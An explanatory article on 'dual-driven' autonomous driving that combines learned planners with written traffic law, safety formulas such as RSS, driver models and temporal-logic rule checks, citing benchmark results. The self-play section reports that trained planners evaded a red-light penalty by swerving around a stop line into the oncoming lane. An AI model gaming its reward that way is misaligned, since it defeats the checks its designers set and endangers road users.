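# Combining Learned Driving Models with Explicit Driving Knowledge: The Dual-Driven Approach to Autonomous Driving

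## What does "dual-driven" mean, and why combine the two?

A self-driving car needs software that decides where to go and how fast. Engineers can train a model on recorded driving or simulated practice, which is a data-driven method, or they can write down what people already know about driving, such as traffic rules, braking distances and the habits of other drivers. The dual-driven approach is the research programme of building driving systems that use both methods. The software in a particular car is a hybrid system if it uses both.

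Suppose a lorry has stopped to unload in the car's lane on a two-lane street. A solid line runs down the middle, and traffic is coming the other way. The planner, the part of the system that chooses the trajectory (the car's positions and speeds over the next few seconds), can have the car wait or cross the line to pass.

A learned planner imitates the driving in its training recordings. If they contain enough drivers who ease out behind a delivery van, wait for a gap, pass and return to their lane, the planner will do something similar, at speeds and distances that other road users expect. But it has no explicit representation of the lane line as a legal limit, and nobody can identify where it checks the gap. If the recordings contain few such scenes, its output is close to a guess.

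A rule-based planner applies explicit calculations and prohibitions. Suppose that passing the lorry takes 40 metres at 5 metres per second. The car spends eight seconds in the wrong lane, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 110 metres in that time, so the road has to be clear for roughly 150 metres. The planner can check that distance every time. But if it also treats the solid line as an absolute prohibition, the car stays behind the lorry until the lorry leaves.

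Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) tested a very similar situation in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* They built ten simulated scenes in which the car must use the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle, and ran eight planners on them, five learned and three rule-based. Six scored zero, and the best scored 9 out of 100.

### The driving task and how a model learns it

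*A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides driving into four steps. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into a description of the scene, including objects such as lorries and lane edges. Prediction estimates where other road users will be in a few seconds. Planning picks the car's trajectory, and control turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

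In a modular design, each step is a separate program that engineers can test and replace on its own. The weakness is that each module has its own training objective, and any information it leaves out of its output is lost to the next module. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor input into a trajectory or control commands. The first attempt at one dates from the 1980s. Some recent designs combine features of both approaches. For example, UniAD, which Zhu and colleagues describe, keeps recognisable modules but trains them together toward a common goal.

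Whether a driving system is modular or end-to-end is a separate question from whether it is hand-written or learned. Perception modules have been learned networks for years, and an engineer can put a hand-written check behind an end-to-end model. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) comes close to treating the two distinctions as one when it describes the older paradigm as a "rule-based modular pipeline".

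Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded expert driving. The model receives the scene at one moment and outputs a trajectory, and training adjusts the model until that trajectory is close to the one the human drove. But small errors build on each other. If the car drifts half a metre toward the kerb, it is somewhere careful drivers rarely go, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and the next error tends to be larger.

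Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward r after each step. Training favours actions with a high expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The designers choose r, so they must decide how heavily to penalise a collision or running a red light. These choices can bring written knowledge into a system that otherwise learns everything by trial and error.

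A planner's score depends on how it is tested. In an open-loop test, engineers compare the planned trajectory with the human driver's in a recording that doesn't respond to the planner. In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices determine what happens next, so any drift affects the rest of the drive. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) ran the same planners both ways in *Towards learning-based planning*. Their imitation-trained planner scored 0.90 out of 1 in the open loop and about 0.68 in the closed loop. A simple planner that follows the lane centre and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how drivers react to the gap ahead, scored 0.30 in the open loop and about 0.75 in the closed loop. Some of its closed-loop advantage may be an artefact, because the simulated traffic used a similar formula in one of the two closed-loop versions.

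### The nuPlan closed-loop score

Those figures come from nuPlan, a benchmark that Karnchanachari and colleagues built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its closed-loop score is now commonly used to evaluate planners, and *ASSCG* (2026), a paper on a planner that uses a language model, still uses it. The original score runs from 0 to 1, but most later papers multiply it by 100.

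| Term | What it checks | How it enters |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | Zero for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, or several objects; half for one object such as a cone | Multiplier |
| Drivable area | Zero for leaving the road surface | Multiplier |
| Driving direction | Zero for more than 6 m against traffic; half for 2 to 6 m | Multiplier |
| Making progress | Zero for too little progress | Multiplier |
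| Time to collision | Whether the car keeps a minimum time margin | Weight 5 |
| Progress along route | Share of the human driver's progress | Weight 5 |
| Speed limit | Size and duration of violations | Weight 4 |
| Comfort | Acceleration, jerk and turning within human ranges | Weight 2 |

For one scene the calculation is:

score = 100 × (product of the four multipliers) × (5T + 5P + 4L + 2C) / 16

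T, P, L and C are the four weighted terms, each between 0 and 1. The benchmark then averages the score over all scenes. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives two of the thresholds: the score is zero if progress is below 20% of the human driver's, and the time to collision must stay above 0.95 seconds.

Suppose the human in the recording drove past the lorry. A planner that waits behind it, and so covers less than a fifth of the human's distance, scores zero. A planner that passes in the oncoming lane at more than about 22 km/h also scores zero, because the direction check has a threshold of 6 metres in one second. A planner that passes at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h), makes 60% of the human's progress and does everything else perfectly scores 100 × 0.5 × 14/16, or about 44. Hallgarten and colleagues had to switch off the direction penalty for their overtaking scenes.

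A high nuPlan score is good evidence that a planner avoids crashes in ordinary traffic but weak evidence that it obeys the law. The score has no term for solid lines, and *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also ignores red lights. A planner can therefore score higher by running one, because stopping reduces progress and hard braking reduces comfort. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that their metrics reward conservative driving over human-like driving. Averaging can also hide how a planner fails, because a few zeros among many near-perfect drives may look like steady, slightly mediocre driving. *nuPlan-R* (2025) therefore adds the share of scenes in which the planner scores above zero.

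### Where the term comes from

The name "dual-driven approach" comes from the September 2024 survey by Zhu and colleagues, which examines what large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, could do for driving. The survey notes that an adult needs about 20 hours of training to pass a driving test because adults already know what a red light is, while engineers must design and train each such element into a driving model. Language models pick up some of this common sense from text. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the field is moving from models built on data alone to hybrids of data and knowledge. They expect the two to coexist for a long time, possibly inside language models, "with the role of knowledge gradually gaining prominence".

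Zhu and colleagues then ask how to integrate the two so that training and implementation become more efficient. Most later arguments for hybrid systems are about safety instead, and a system could easily improve in one respect and get worse in the other. On a three-step scale of how far language models solve the field's problems, Zhu and colleagues put end-to-end training efficiency on the middle step, meaning that the models have shown some ability to improve it but may not fully solve the problem.

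Other researchers use different terms, and some of these conflict. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes three paradigms. The rule-driven paradigm uses handwritten rules, which cope badly with noise and complexity. The data-driven paradigm relies on large datasets and inherits their gaps. The knowledge-driven paradigm adds general understanding and common sense to the data-driven one. The paper's example is a person who has only seen an ostrich in a zoo but still recognises one running down a road. The paper explicitly contrasts this kind of knowledge with "predefined human rules".

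*A survey of decision-making and planning methods for self-driving vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts predefined rules at the core of the knowledge-driven family, which also includes game theory, search and optimisation. It calls any combination of these with learning a "hybrid method". A list of if-then traffic rules therefore counts as knowledge-driven for Hu and colleagues, although it is precisely what Li and colleagues want to leave behind. The wider grouping is also a little odd, because a search algorithm contains no knowledge of driving until somebody specifies what it should avoid.

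A German research consortium prefers a third name, "knowledge augmented machine learning". Its paper, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022), counts laws of physics, databases of facts, common behaviour and even counterexamples as knowledge. Researchers also use "dual-driven" outside driving. *Data and domain knowledge dual‐driven artificial intelligence* (Nie, Jiang and colleagues) uses it for machine learning in general and takes its applications from the marine field.

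### Four kinds of knowledge

At least four different things travel under the word "knowledge" in these surveys, and the stopped lorry involves all of them.

Traffic law forbids crossing the solid line and determines who has priority. It is written by legislatures, varies between jurisdictions, and has exceptions. Physical and safety models provide the figure of 150 metres of clear road, along with braking distances and tyre grip. These models hold in every country, but their accuracy depends on measurements such as the speed of the oncoming car.

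Models of human drivers describe what people tend to do, such as whether an oncoming driver will slow down a little to let the car back in. The Intelligent Driver Model covers the simple case of one car following another, though any particular driver may depart from it. The rest is general common sense, for example that a lorry with its tail-lift down will not move for some minutes, while one in a queue at a red light will move shortly and should not be overtaken.

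Departing from a traffic law, a physical limit or a driver model means something different in each case. Breaking a traffic law may occasionally be right, but no car can brake harder than its tyres allow. Drivers often behave differently from what the driver model predicts, and the planner has to expect this. Software that treats all three as rules with equal force will be wrong about some of them.

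The four kinds of knowledge also differ in how easily people can write them down. The formula for braking distance is one line of algebra. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that there may not yet be a way to summarise some of what good driving requires, such as the intuitive judgement of experienced drivers in critical moments. Explicit driving knowledge includes all four kinds, but only the parts that someone has stated in a form people can read and check. Common sense in a language model's weights counts only once it is expressed as a statement people can inspect.

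### The case for combining, and what its supporters concede

The first argument for combining the two is that training data barely cover the long tail of rare driving situations. Wörmann and colleagues note that recordings of critical scenes are scarce because of cost and, in some cases, ethics. For example, it would be unethical to stage a near miss with a child to collect data. A braking formula needs no such recordings and holds even on streets where no test car has driven.

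This argument is weaker than it looks, because opponents of written rules also appeal to the long tail. Nebot and Berrio Perez rightly say that nobody can hand-code a rule for every odd case. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) studied why PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that does very well on ordinary nuPlan scenes, does badly on hard ones. PDM-Closed compares 15 candidate trajectories at each step, but all of them follow paths fixed at the start of the drive, and none changes lane. When an obstacle blocks those paths, the car is stuck. Many of the hard scenes needed only better geometry, and a rule-based planner with lane changes and fresh route-finding could handle them. Others involved an ambiguous right of way or social norms, and Ghosh and colleagues doubt that better rules would help with those. Written knowledge covers the part of the long tail that somebody can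 describe in advance, which includes most of the lorry example.

The second argument for combining the two is legality. Imitation learning makes a model's output resemble human driving, but that doesn't guarantee the car will stop at a given stop line. Hu and colleagues want the written component to provide that guarantee while the learned component adapts to messy traffic. Many systems already divide the work in roughly this way. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), learned methods mostly handle upper-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and conventional methods serve as a safety layer beneath them.

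Supporters also expect a hybrid to be easier to explain. If a written check rejects a trajectory because the gap was 120 metres and the rule required 150, an engineer can read that reason and dispute it. However, the surveys tend to overlook that a check at the end of the chain explains only why a trajectory was rejected, not why the learned model proposed it.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge several problems with combining the two. Learned models and rule systems use different data formats and forms of reasoning, and joining them can cause malfunctions or degrade performance. The combined system is more complex than either half and needs continual tuning. As rules accumulate, planning slows down and the driving gets overcautious. In extreme situations, a learned strategy may also break a written rule, and Hu and colleagues warn of "decision chaos or even system collapse". In a milder conflict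 behind the lorry, the learned model might output a plan to pull out when a rule prohibits it, and the car could edge out and back. Any hybrid system must handle such conflicts, and there are several ways to do it. Ghosh and colleagues lower the penalties for wrong-way and off-road driving once the planner detects a blocked lane.

### The case for data and practice alone

Learned driving models may not need explicit driving knowledge. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that models trained on millions of hours of fleet driving already respond sensibly to construction zones and emergency vehicles without anyone having programmed the response. Their main example is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. They describe training in two stages, first by imitating good human drivers and then by reinforcement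 learning on rare and dangerous cases, many of them synthetic. The industry's move in this direction is good evidence of what companies expect to scale, but weaker evidence of how a hybrid would have performed on the same roads.

The stronger evidence comes from simulated practice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, trained a planner by self-play, in which copies of one model drive among each other and learn from the result. The planner covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine, with no human driving data. It beat specialist systems, some of them carefully hand-designed, on three benchmarks including nuPlan. It averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the method to models that work from images, though its simulator cannot represent debris, unusual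 obstacles or weather.

Yet the Apple system retains some written knowledge. Its reward includes penalties for running red lights and stop signs, drifting out of lane and accelerating harshly. In a follow-up, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar planners on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no penalty for crossing stop lines. (The map did not distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs, and they found the Apple paper inconsistent on the point.) They tested the planners in CARLA, a driving simulator that does require a stop, and watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, there was nobody the car needed to yield to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created danger.

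So the planner mostly learned to yield through practice, because collisions are penalised, but it did not learn to stop at an empty junction, where failing to stop causes no collision. Running a red light was also penalised, but the planner could avoid the penalty by driving around the stop line, which the simulator drew across the entering lane only. The car had swung into the oncoming lane to do this in about 16% of the 110 light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Their planners also got stuck in a situation similar to the lorry scene, where the car pulled out to pass, met an oncoming vehicle, and both braked and neither gave way. These failures don't refute self-play, since the Tartu models were about a tenth the size of Apple's, and the better-studied of the two had 57 years of simulated experience, compared with 9,500 for Apple's.

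Advocates of data can answer the objection about conventions by adding a little human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) accept that pure self-play can produce effective but "alien" habits that do not fit with human drivers. They correct for this with 30 minutes of recorded demonstrations and no rule book. That may well be enough for customs such as how to merge. The approach is less convincing for law, because human drivers speed and roll through stop signs, and a model that copies them faithfully will do the same. Nebot and Berrio Perez themselves list legality among the outcomes that the second training stage should reward, and somebody has to write down what counts as legal before a computer can reward it.

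The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both need some written knowledge during training, even if it is only a few terms in a reward. They disagree about whether the car should also use explicit rules while driving. A penalty in training makes the car less likely to run a red light, but supporters of hybrid systems want a separate check that can prevent it.

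## How is driving knowledge written so that a machine can use it?

Before a computer can reward or check lawful driving, someone has to translate traffic laws into conditions the computer can evaluate. The German rule on following distance is a useful example because it is short and contains no number. Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) says that drivers must generally keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can stop even if it brakes suddenly.

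### From the wording to observable facts

Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, worked through this sentence with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company. Their account appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). They first listed the terms that need a definition: "distance", "preceding", "vehicle", "generally", "large enough" and "stopping behind". Lawyers then defined each term through simpler ones, until they reached things the team assumed a car's sensors could observe.

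Interpreting "large enough" requires the stopping distance, which depends on speed, reaction time and braking distance. Braking distance depends on the road surface, tyres, weather and temperature, and the lawyers could define it only partially. The meaning of "distance" also had to be decided, since the word can also refer to a gap in time.

The team kept the basic terms in an ontology, a structured vocabulary of kinds of things, such as vehicles, and relations between them, such as "in front of". *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) surveys ontologies and the related knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. People can read and correct both. But experts have to build most of them by hand, and the rules attached to them work well at a familiar type of junction but badly in unforeseen scenes.

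### A number for "large enough"

The best-known formula for a safe distance comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The researchers worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is an interpretation of the "duty of care", the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS starts from five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They should also be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another.

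The first of these becomes a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might, at b_f. For a response time ρ the rear car has not reacted and may even be accelerating, at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r until it stops. The distance is safe if the cars do not collide in this scenario. With v_r and v_f as the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum is:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f))

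Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes, reaches 22 m/s, and needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough. Once the rear car is faster than the front car in this scenario, it stays faster, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

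RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too small. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The car starts at a safe gap, and every dangerous period ends without a collision, with the car either back at a safe gap or stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the safe distances for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

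The proof holds only if the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_f, but the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², the required gap in the example falls to about 26 metres. If the front car could stop dead, the gap would rise to 81.5 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the braking values. They present the choice as a trade-off between assumptions that rarely fail and a car that drives at a useful pace.

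*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how earlier researchers made the StVO's wording on following distance precise, using court interpretations and the German rule of thumb "half the speedometer", meaning half the speed in km/h, read as metres. At 72 km/h, the rule gives 36 metres. A car following at 40 metres would satisfy it but fail the RSS test with the values above, and the law's wording alone does not settle which is right.

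RSS has a second formula for cars that approach each other, as in the lorry example, where the car passes in the oncoming lane at 5 m/s and meets traffic travelling at 50 km/h. Both drivers have to stop, and the one in the wrong lane has to brake harder. With the same response time and acceleration, and braking of 4 m/s² for the passing car and 3 m/s² for the oncoming one, the minimum safe distance is about 69 metres. The 150 metres calculated earlier is the clear road the car needs to finish passing without making anyone brake.

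### From a distance to a verdict

A driver has to keep the distance throughout the drive, so the rule needs some way to refer to time. Temporal logic is a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The following-distance rule becomes:

always (if another vehicle precedes the car, then gap > d)

*SanDRA* (2025), which describes a method for checking a language model's driving decisions, encodes section 4(1) in this way. Its distance condition is true only if the gap exceeds the calculated safe distance. Most traffic rules rely on "always", but *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes dangerous events rather than rules and mainly needs "eventually" and "until". Its formulas also use the RSS distance, though another safety measure could replace it.

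Linear temporal logic deals with the order of events, and metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "within three seconds". Signal temporal logic (STL) works on measured quantities such as speed and distance. As well as true or false, it can give a number called the robustness value, which is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if the car broke it. The size of the number is the margin by which the car kept or broke the rule.

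For a simple condition such as gap > d, the robustness is gap − d. For "A and B", it is the smaller of the robustness values of A and B, and for "A or B", it is the larger. For "always A", it is the smallest robustness value of A over the period, and for "eventually A", it is the largest.

Suppose d stays at 56.5 metres and the car measures gaps of 60, 58 and 55 metres. The margins are 3.5, 1.5 and −1.5 metres, so "always keep the distance" has a robustness of −1.5 metres. The car broke the rule, and at the worst moment it was 1.5 metres too close.

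In real traffic, the required distance d changes with the speeds. If the rear car had slowed to 18 m/s by the third reading while the front car stayed at 20 m/s, d would have fallen to 44 metres. The gap of 55 metres would then have been more than enough, and the robustness of the whole sequence would have been +1.5. Robustness doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts, so a car that is 1.5 metres too close for a second gets the same value as one that stays that close for an hour.

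Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, note that other researchers had used STL to measure how well a car keeps to basic limits on speed and lane position, and to express the RSS distance. That work did not cover more elaborate rules, such as those on overtaking or merging.

A legal check must still account for the word "generally", and nobody can list every exception. Vehicles in a convoy may drive closer together, for example, and so may cars moving off from a queue. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote the rule twice. One version detects clear compliance and exempts only convoys from the distance requirement. The other detects clear violations and applies only to vehicles outside a convoy that are travelling faster than 10 m/s. Neither version classifies a car moving at 5 m/s with a short gap, so the software leaves the case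 open. This seems right for a legal check, but a planner must still choose an action in such cases.

### Writing down how people drive

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which set the speed of the simple planner in the nuPlan comparison, gives the acceleration of a car from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the speed Δv at which it is closing in:

acceleration = a_max × (1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²)

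s* = s₀ + τ·v + v·Δv / (2·√(a_max·b))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, a_max and b are the driver's usual acceleration and braking, and s* is the gap the driver wants. That gap is the sum of a minimum s₀, a time gap τ multiplied by the speed, and an extra amount if the car is closing in on the one ahead. On an empty road the last term disappears, and the car speeds up to v₀. As the actual gap shrinks toward s*, the last term grows and the car slows down.

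*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung et al., 2021) lists the recommended IDM values for motorways: v₀ = 30 m/s, τ = 1 second, s₀ = 2 metres, a_max = 3 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². With these values, a car following another at a steady 20 m/s settles at a gap of about 25 metres. If the gap were 56.5 metres, the minimum in the RSS example, the model would accelerate at almost 2 m/s² to close it. A hybrid system that uses IDM to predict traffic and RSS to check its own plans will therefore predict that other drivers follow at less than half the distance it keeps itself.

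Bhattacharyya and colleagues used data to adjust the model without changing its equation. Their method, particle filtering, starts with many guesses at a driver's parameters and uses each one to predict where the car will be a moment later. It then favours the guesses whose predictions were closest to the recorded position, adds a little random variation and repeats the step. In the motorway experiments, the researchers estimated only two parameters, the desired speed and the amount of randomness in the driver's acceleration.

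They tested the fitted model on 30 motorway scenes of 20 cars each. In congested traffic from Los Angeles, its predicted positions were off by 5.9 metres after five seconds, compared with 27.8 metres for IDM with its recommended values and 10.4 metres for a neural network trained by imitation. But assuming that every car keeps its current speed was nearly as accurate, with an error of 6.2 metres. On free-flowing German motorways, that assumption gave an error of 2.4 metres, compared with 8.0 for the fitted model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that the fitted model did worse there because they had left the minimum gap and the time gap at their default values.

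The equation made the simulated driving safer. No version of IDM caused a collision in the motorway scenes, while the neural network averaged 53 collisions in the congested scenes and 15 in the free-flowing ones. This protection covers only the situation the equation was designed for. Plain IDM caused collisions in a merging test because it reacts only to the car ahead in its own lane. An extended version, with a parameter for how readily a driver yields, caused no collisions in that test after Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted it to data.

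### How much traffic law exists in this form

Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2025) argue that self-driving cars should have a version of the traffic rules that captures the content of the laws written for people and that software can execute automatically. No country is close to having a complete version. Manas and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, most research covered only some of the rules, such as those for motorway driving or basic traffic lights. They call encoding even one full traffic code daunting.

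The German motorway project by Westhofen and colleagues shows how much work it takes to formalise traffic rules. They identified just over 160 relevant rules in the StVO and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms. The 111 rules needed more than 600 terms, about half of them directly observable. Fewer than 60 terms could not be fully defined, but a single incomplete term makes a rule incomplete, and only 62% of the 111 rules were complete. The team built simulated test scenes for 26 rules.

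*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits four of China's national traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions and labels each with the road situations to which it applies. The overview in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) and a paper on Queensland by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in the same proceedings as the German motorway project, describe several smaller efforts.

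| Source of law | What researchers have encoded | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 111 motorway rules; in other projects, selected rules for dual carriageways, intersections and overtaking | Ontology with logical formulas; temporal logic |
| China | 310 provisions | Labels for the situations where each applies, with requirements in words |
| Queensland | Overtaking rules | Logic of duties and permissions with exceptions |
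| United Kingdom | 23 road rules | Structured English and Boolean logic |
| United States | A prototype regulation database, begun in 2021 | Digitised rules |
| Vienna Convention on Road Traffic | Safe distance and some other rules | Higher-order logic |

The totals in this table are not comparable, because each German rule is a formula that software can evaluate, while each Chinese provision is a sentence with labels that software uses to decide when to look it up. Traffic signs are easier to encode than general duties because each sign has a narrow meaning and a known location. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests in closed loop whether planners obey traffic signs, and it includes automatic checkers for 34 of them.

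Encoded law can also be added to a map. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to more than 1,500 km of roads in nine areas of China and the United States where robotaxis operate. They also installed a compliance monitor in 20 self-driving systems at a Chinese competition, where the cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic. The monitor found that 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally and that more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority. Experts confirmed these findings. The organisers had designed the 15 scenes to provoke violations, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary driving, but the test indicates that software can detect such violations on a real road.

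### Language models as translators

Formalising rules by hand takes lawyers and logicians a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Some earlier programs matched each sentence to one of a fixed set of patterns and filled in that pattern's blanks. TR2MTL (2024) instead used a language model to reason step by step from a traffic rule to a formula in metric temporal logic, which a person then reviewed. Its reported accuracy was high on a dataset its developers had assembled. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), language models are now the most common tools for translating text into temporal logic and outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

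Traffic law is harder than those results suggest. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, could translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts had derived all 20 rules from a single road marking, the solid white line. In their method, the model first identifies who may or may not do what, then describes the road scene the rule assumes, writes the code, and explains it.

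This produced 15 correct translations out of 20. The same model, given 19 worked examples and no such steps, got 12 right. It got 11 right when the input was in simplified, more regular English. With so few rules, these differences are weak evidence that one method is better. The error rate matters more, because even the best method got one rule in four wrong, which is far too many for a car to use the translations without review.

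The courts had ruled that if a lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the solid line, the driver must not begin to overtake. None of the three methods captured this connection between the narrow lane and the prohibition, a failure that would matter for the stopped lorry. The model also tended to turn rules such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions, partly because Prolog has no built-in way to express time.

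Jian and colleagues studied an earlier step, finding which provisions apply to a scene. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to choose labels for each provision from a list of 227 scene labels such as "T-intersection". Without extra training, the model found 96% of the labels that belonged to a provision, but only 19% of the labels it chose were correct. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, it often added "intersection" even when the text did not. After they trained a short set of prompts for each label, 76% of the model's choices were correct, and it still found 95% of the right labels.

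The model then had to state what the car must and must not do in 896 combinations of labels. Its answers scored 0.73 out of 1 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. These scores are only a rough guide to legal correctness, because they measure how many words an answer shares with an expert's answer, and leaving out the word "not" would lower the score very little.

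Newer and larger models would probably make fewer of these logical mistakes. But GPT-4.1 also produced conditions such as "safe distance" with no number attached, and no translator can supply a number from a statute that doesn't give one. Manas and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English and an ordinary program converts them to temporal logic. This makes the conversion predictable, but the experts still have to interpret the law.

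### What resists encoding

Legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" on purpose, so that courts can judge each case. An engineer has to replace them with a threshold. For a safe distance, the threshold can come from court decisions or from a regulator. Manas and colleagues describe a third source, statistics on human driving. One group analysed hundreds of recorded lane changes to find out how far a car usually moves sideways before it interferes with others. This gives a usable number, but it makes common habits the standard, including bad ones. Another group allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5%, to match how police enforce the limits rather than the limits as written.

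Exceptions create a similar problem. Bhuiyan and colleagues use defeasible deontic logic, which represents duties, prohibitions and permissions and lets a specific rule override a general one. In an example from Manas and colleagues that fits the lorry, a base rule forbids crossing a solid line, but an exception allows it in order to pass a stalled vehicle "with caution". The software then needs definitions of "stalled" and "caution", and it is unclear whether a lorry being unloaded counts as stalled. Zin and colleagues found that their generated code captured many exceptions introduced by "unless" but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority. People usually have to supply that order of priority, called a rule hierarchy, separately.

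Traffic laws also vary by place and change over time. Turning right at a red light is legal in most US states and illegal in some other countries, and speed limits can differ between cities in the same country. Once a revised law takes effect, a car with the old version may break it while passing all its own checks. Each encoded rule therefore needs a record of where and when it applies, and somebody has to keep the rules and these records up to date. Updating a database is easier than retraining a model, because an engineer can replace one entry and leave the rest alone.

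Some rules depend on facts that the car cannot establish. The safe distance depends on road grip, which a rain sensor indicates only roughly. Another German solid-line rule sometimes allows properly stored cargo to protrude over the line, but no camera can reliably judge how well a load is secured. In the system by Jian and colleagues, a provision applies only if all its labels match the scene, so a car that fails to recognise a work zone does not retrieve the work-zone rules.

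Engineers and lawyers can also use the same word for different things. Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem. The lawyer's term and the system's term should refer to exactly the same objects. In their example, a lawyer may count trams as "vehicles", while an engineer may train the perception system on images that contain no trams. The car could then follow a tram too closely even though its distance formula is correct.

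## How can rules shape a model while it is trained?

Once a driving rule is written as a formula, engineers can use it to train a model. They can add a penalty for breaking the rule to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. They can also have a rule-based program score trajectories and train the model to match those scores, or use reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the rule. Each method changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the car can then drive without the formula.

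### Penalties in the loss

An early example is *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the robotaxi company Waymo. It trained a planner to imitate about 60 days of human driving. With imitation alone, the planner either got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street or hit the car. The researchers then added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

The planner works on a top-down picture of the scene and estimates, for each pixel, the probability that the car will cover it. The collision penalty is:

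collision loss = (1 / number of pixels) × Σ (probability that the car covers the pixel) × (1 if another object covers it, otherwise 0)

The off-road penalty has the same form, with a 1 for every pixel that isn't road. Both penalties change smoothly with the model's weights, so the training algorithm can calculate how to adjust each weight to reduce the overlap.

The recordings contain no collisions, so a model that copies them well rarely triggers the penalty. Bansal and colleagues therefore created examples of bad driving. They moved the car by up to half a metre in the middle of a recorded trajectory, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new position. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The imitation term rewards copying these mistakes while the penalty discourages it, so they switched off the imitation term in a random half of the training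 examples.

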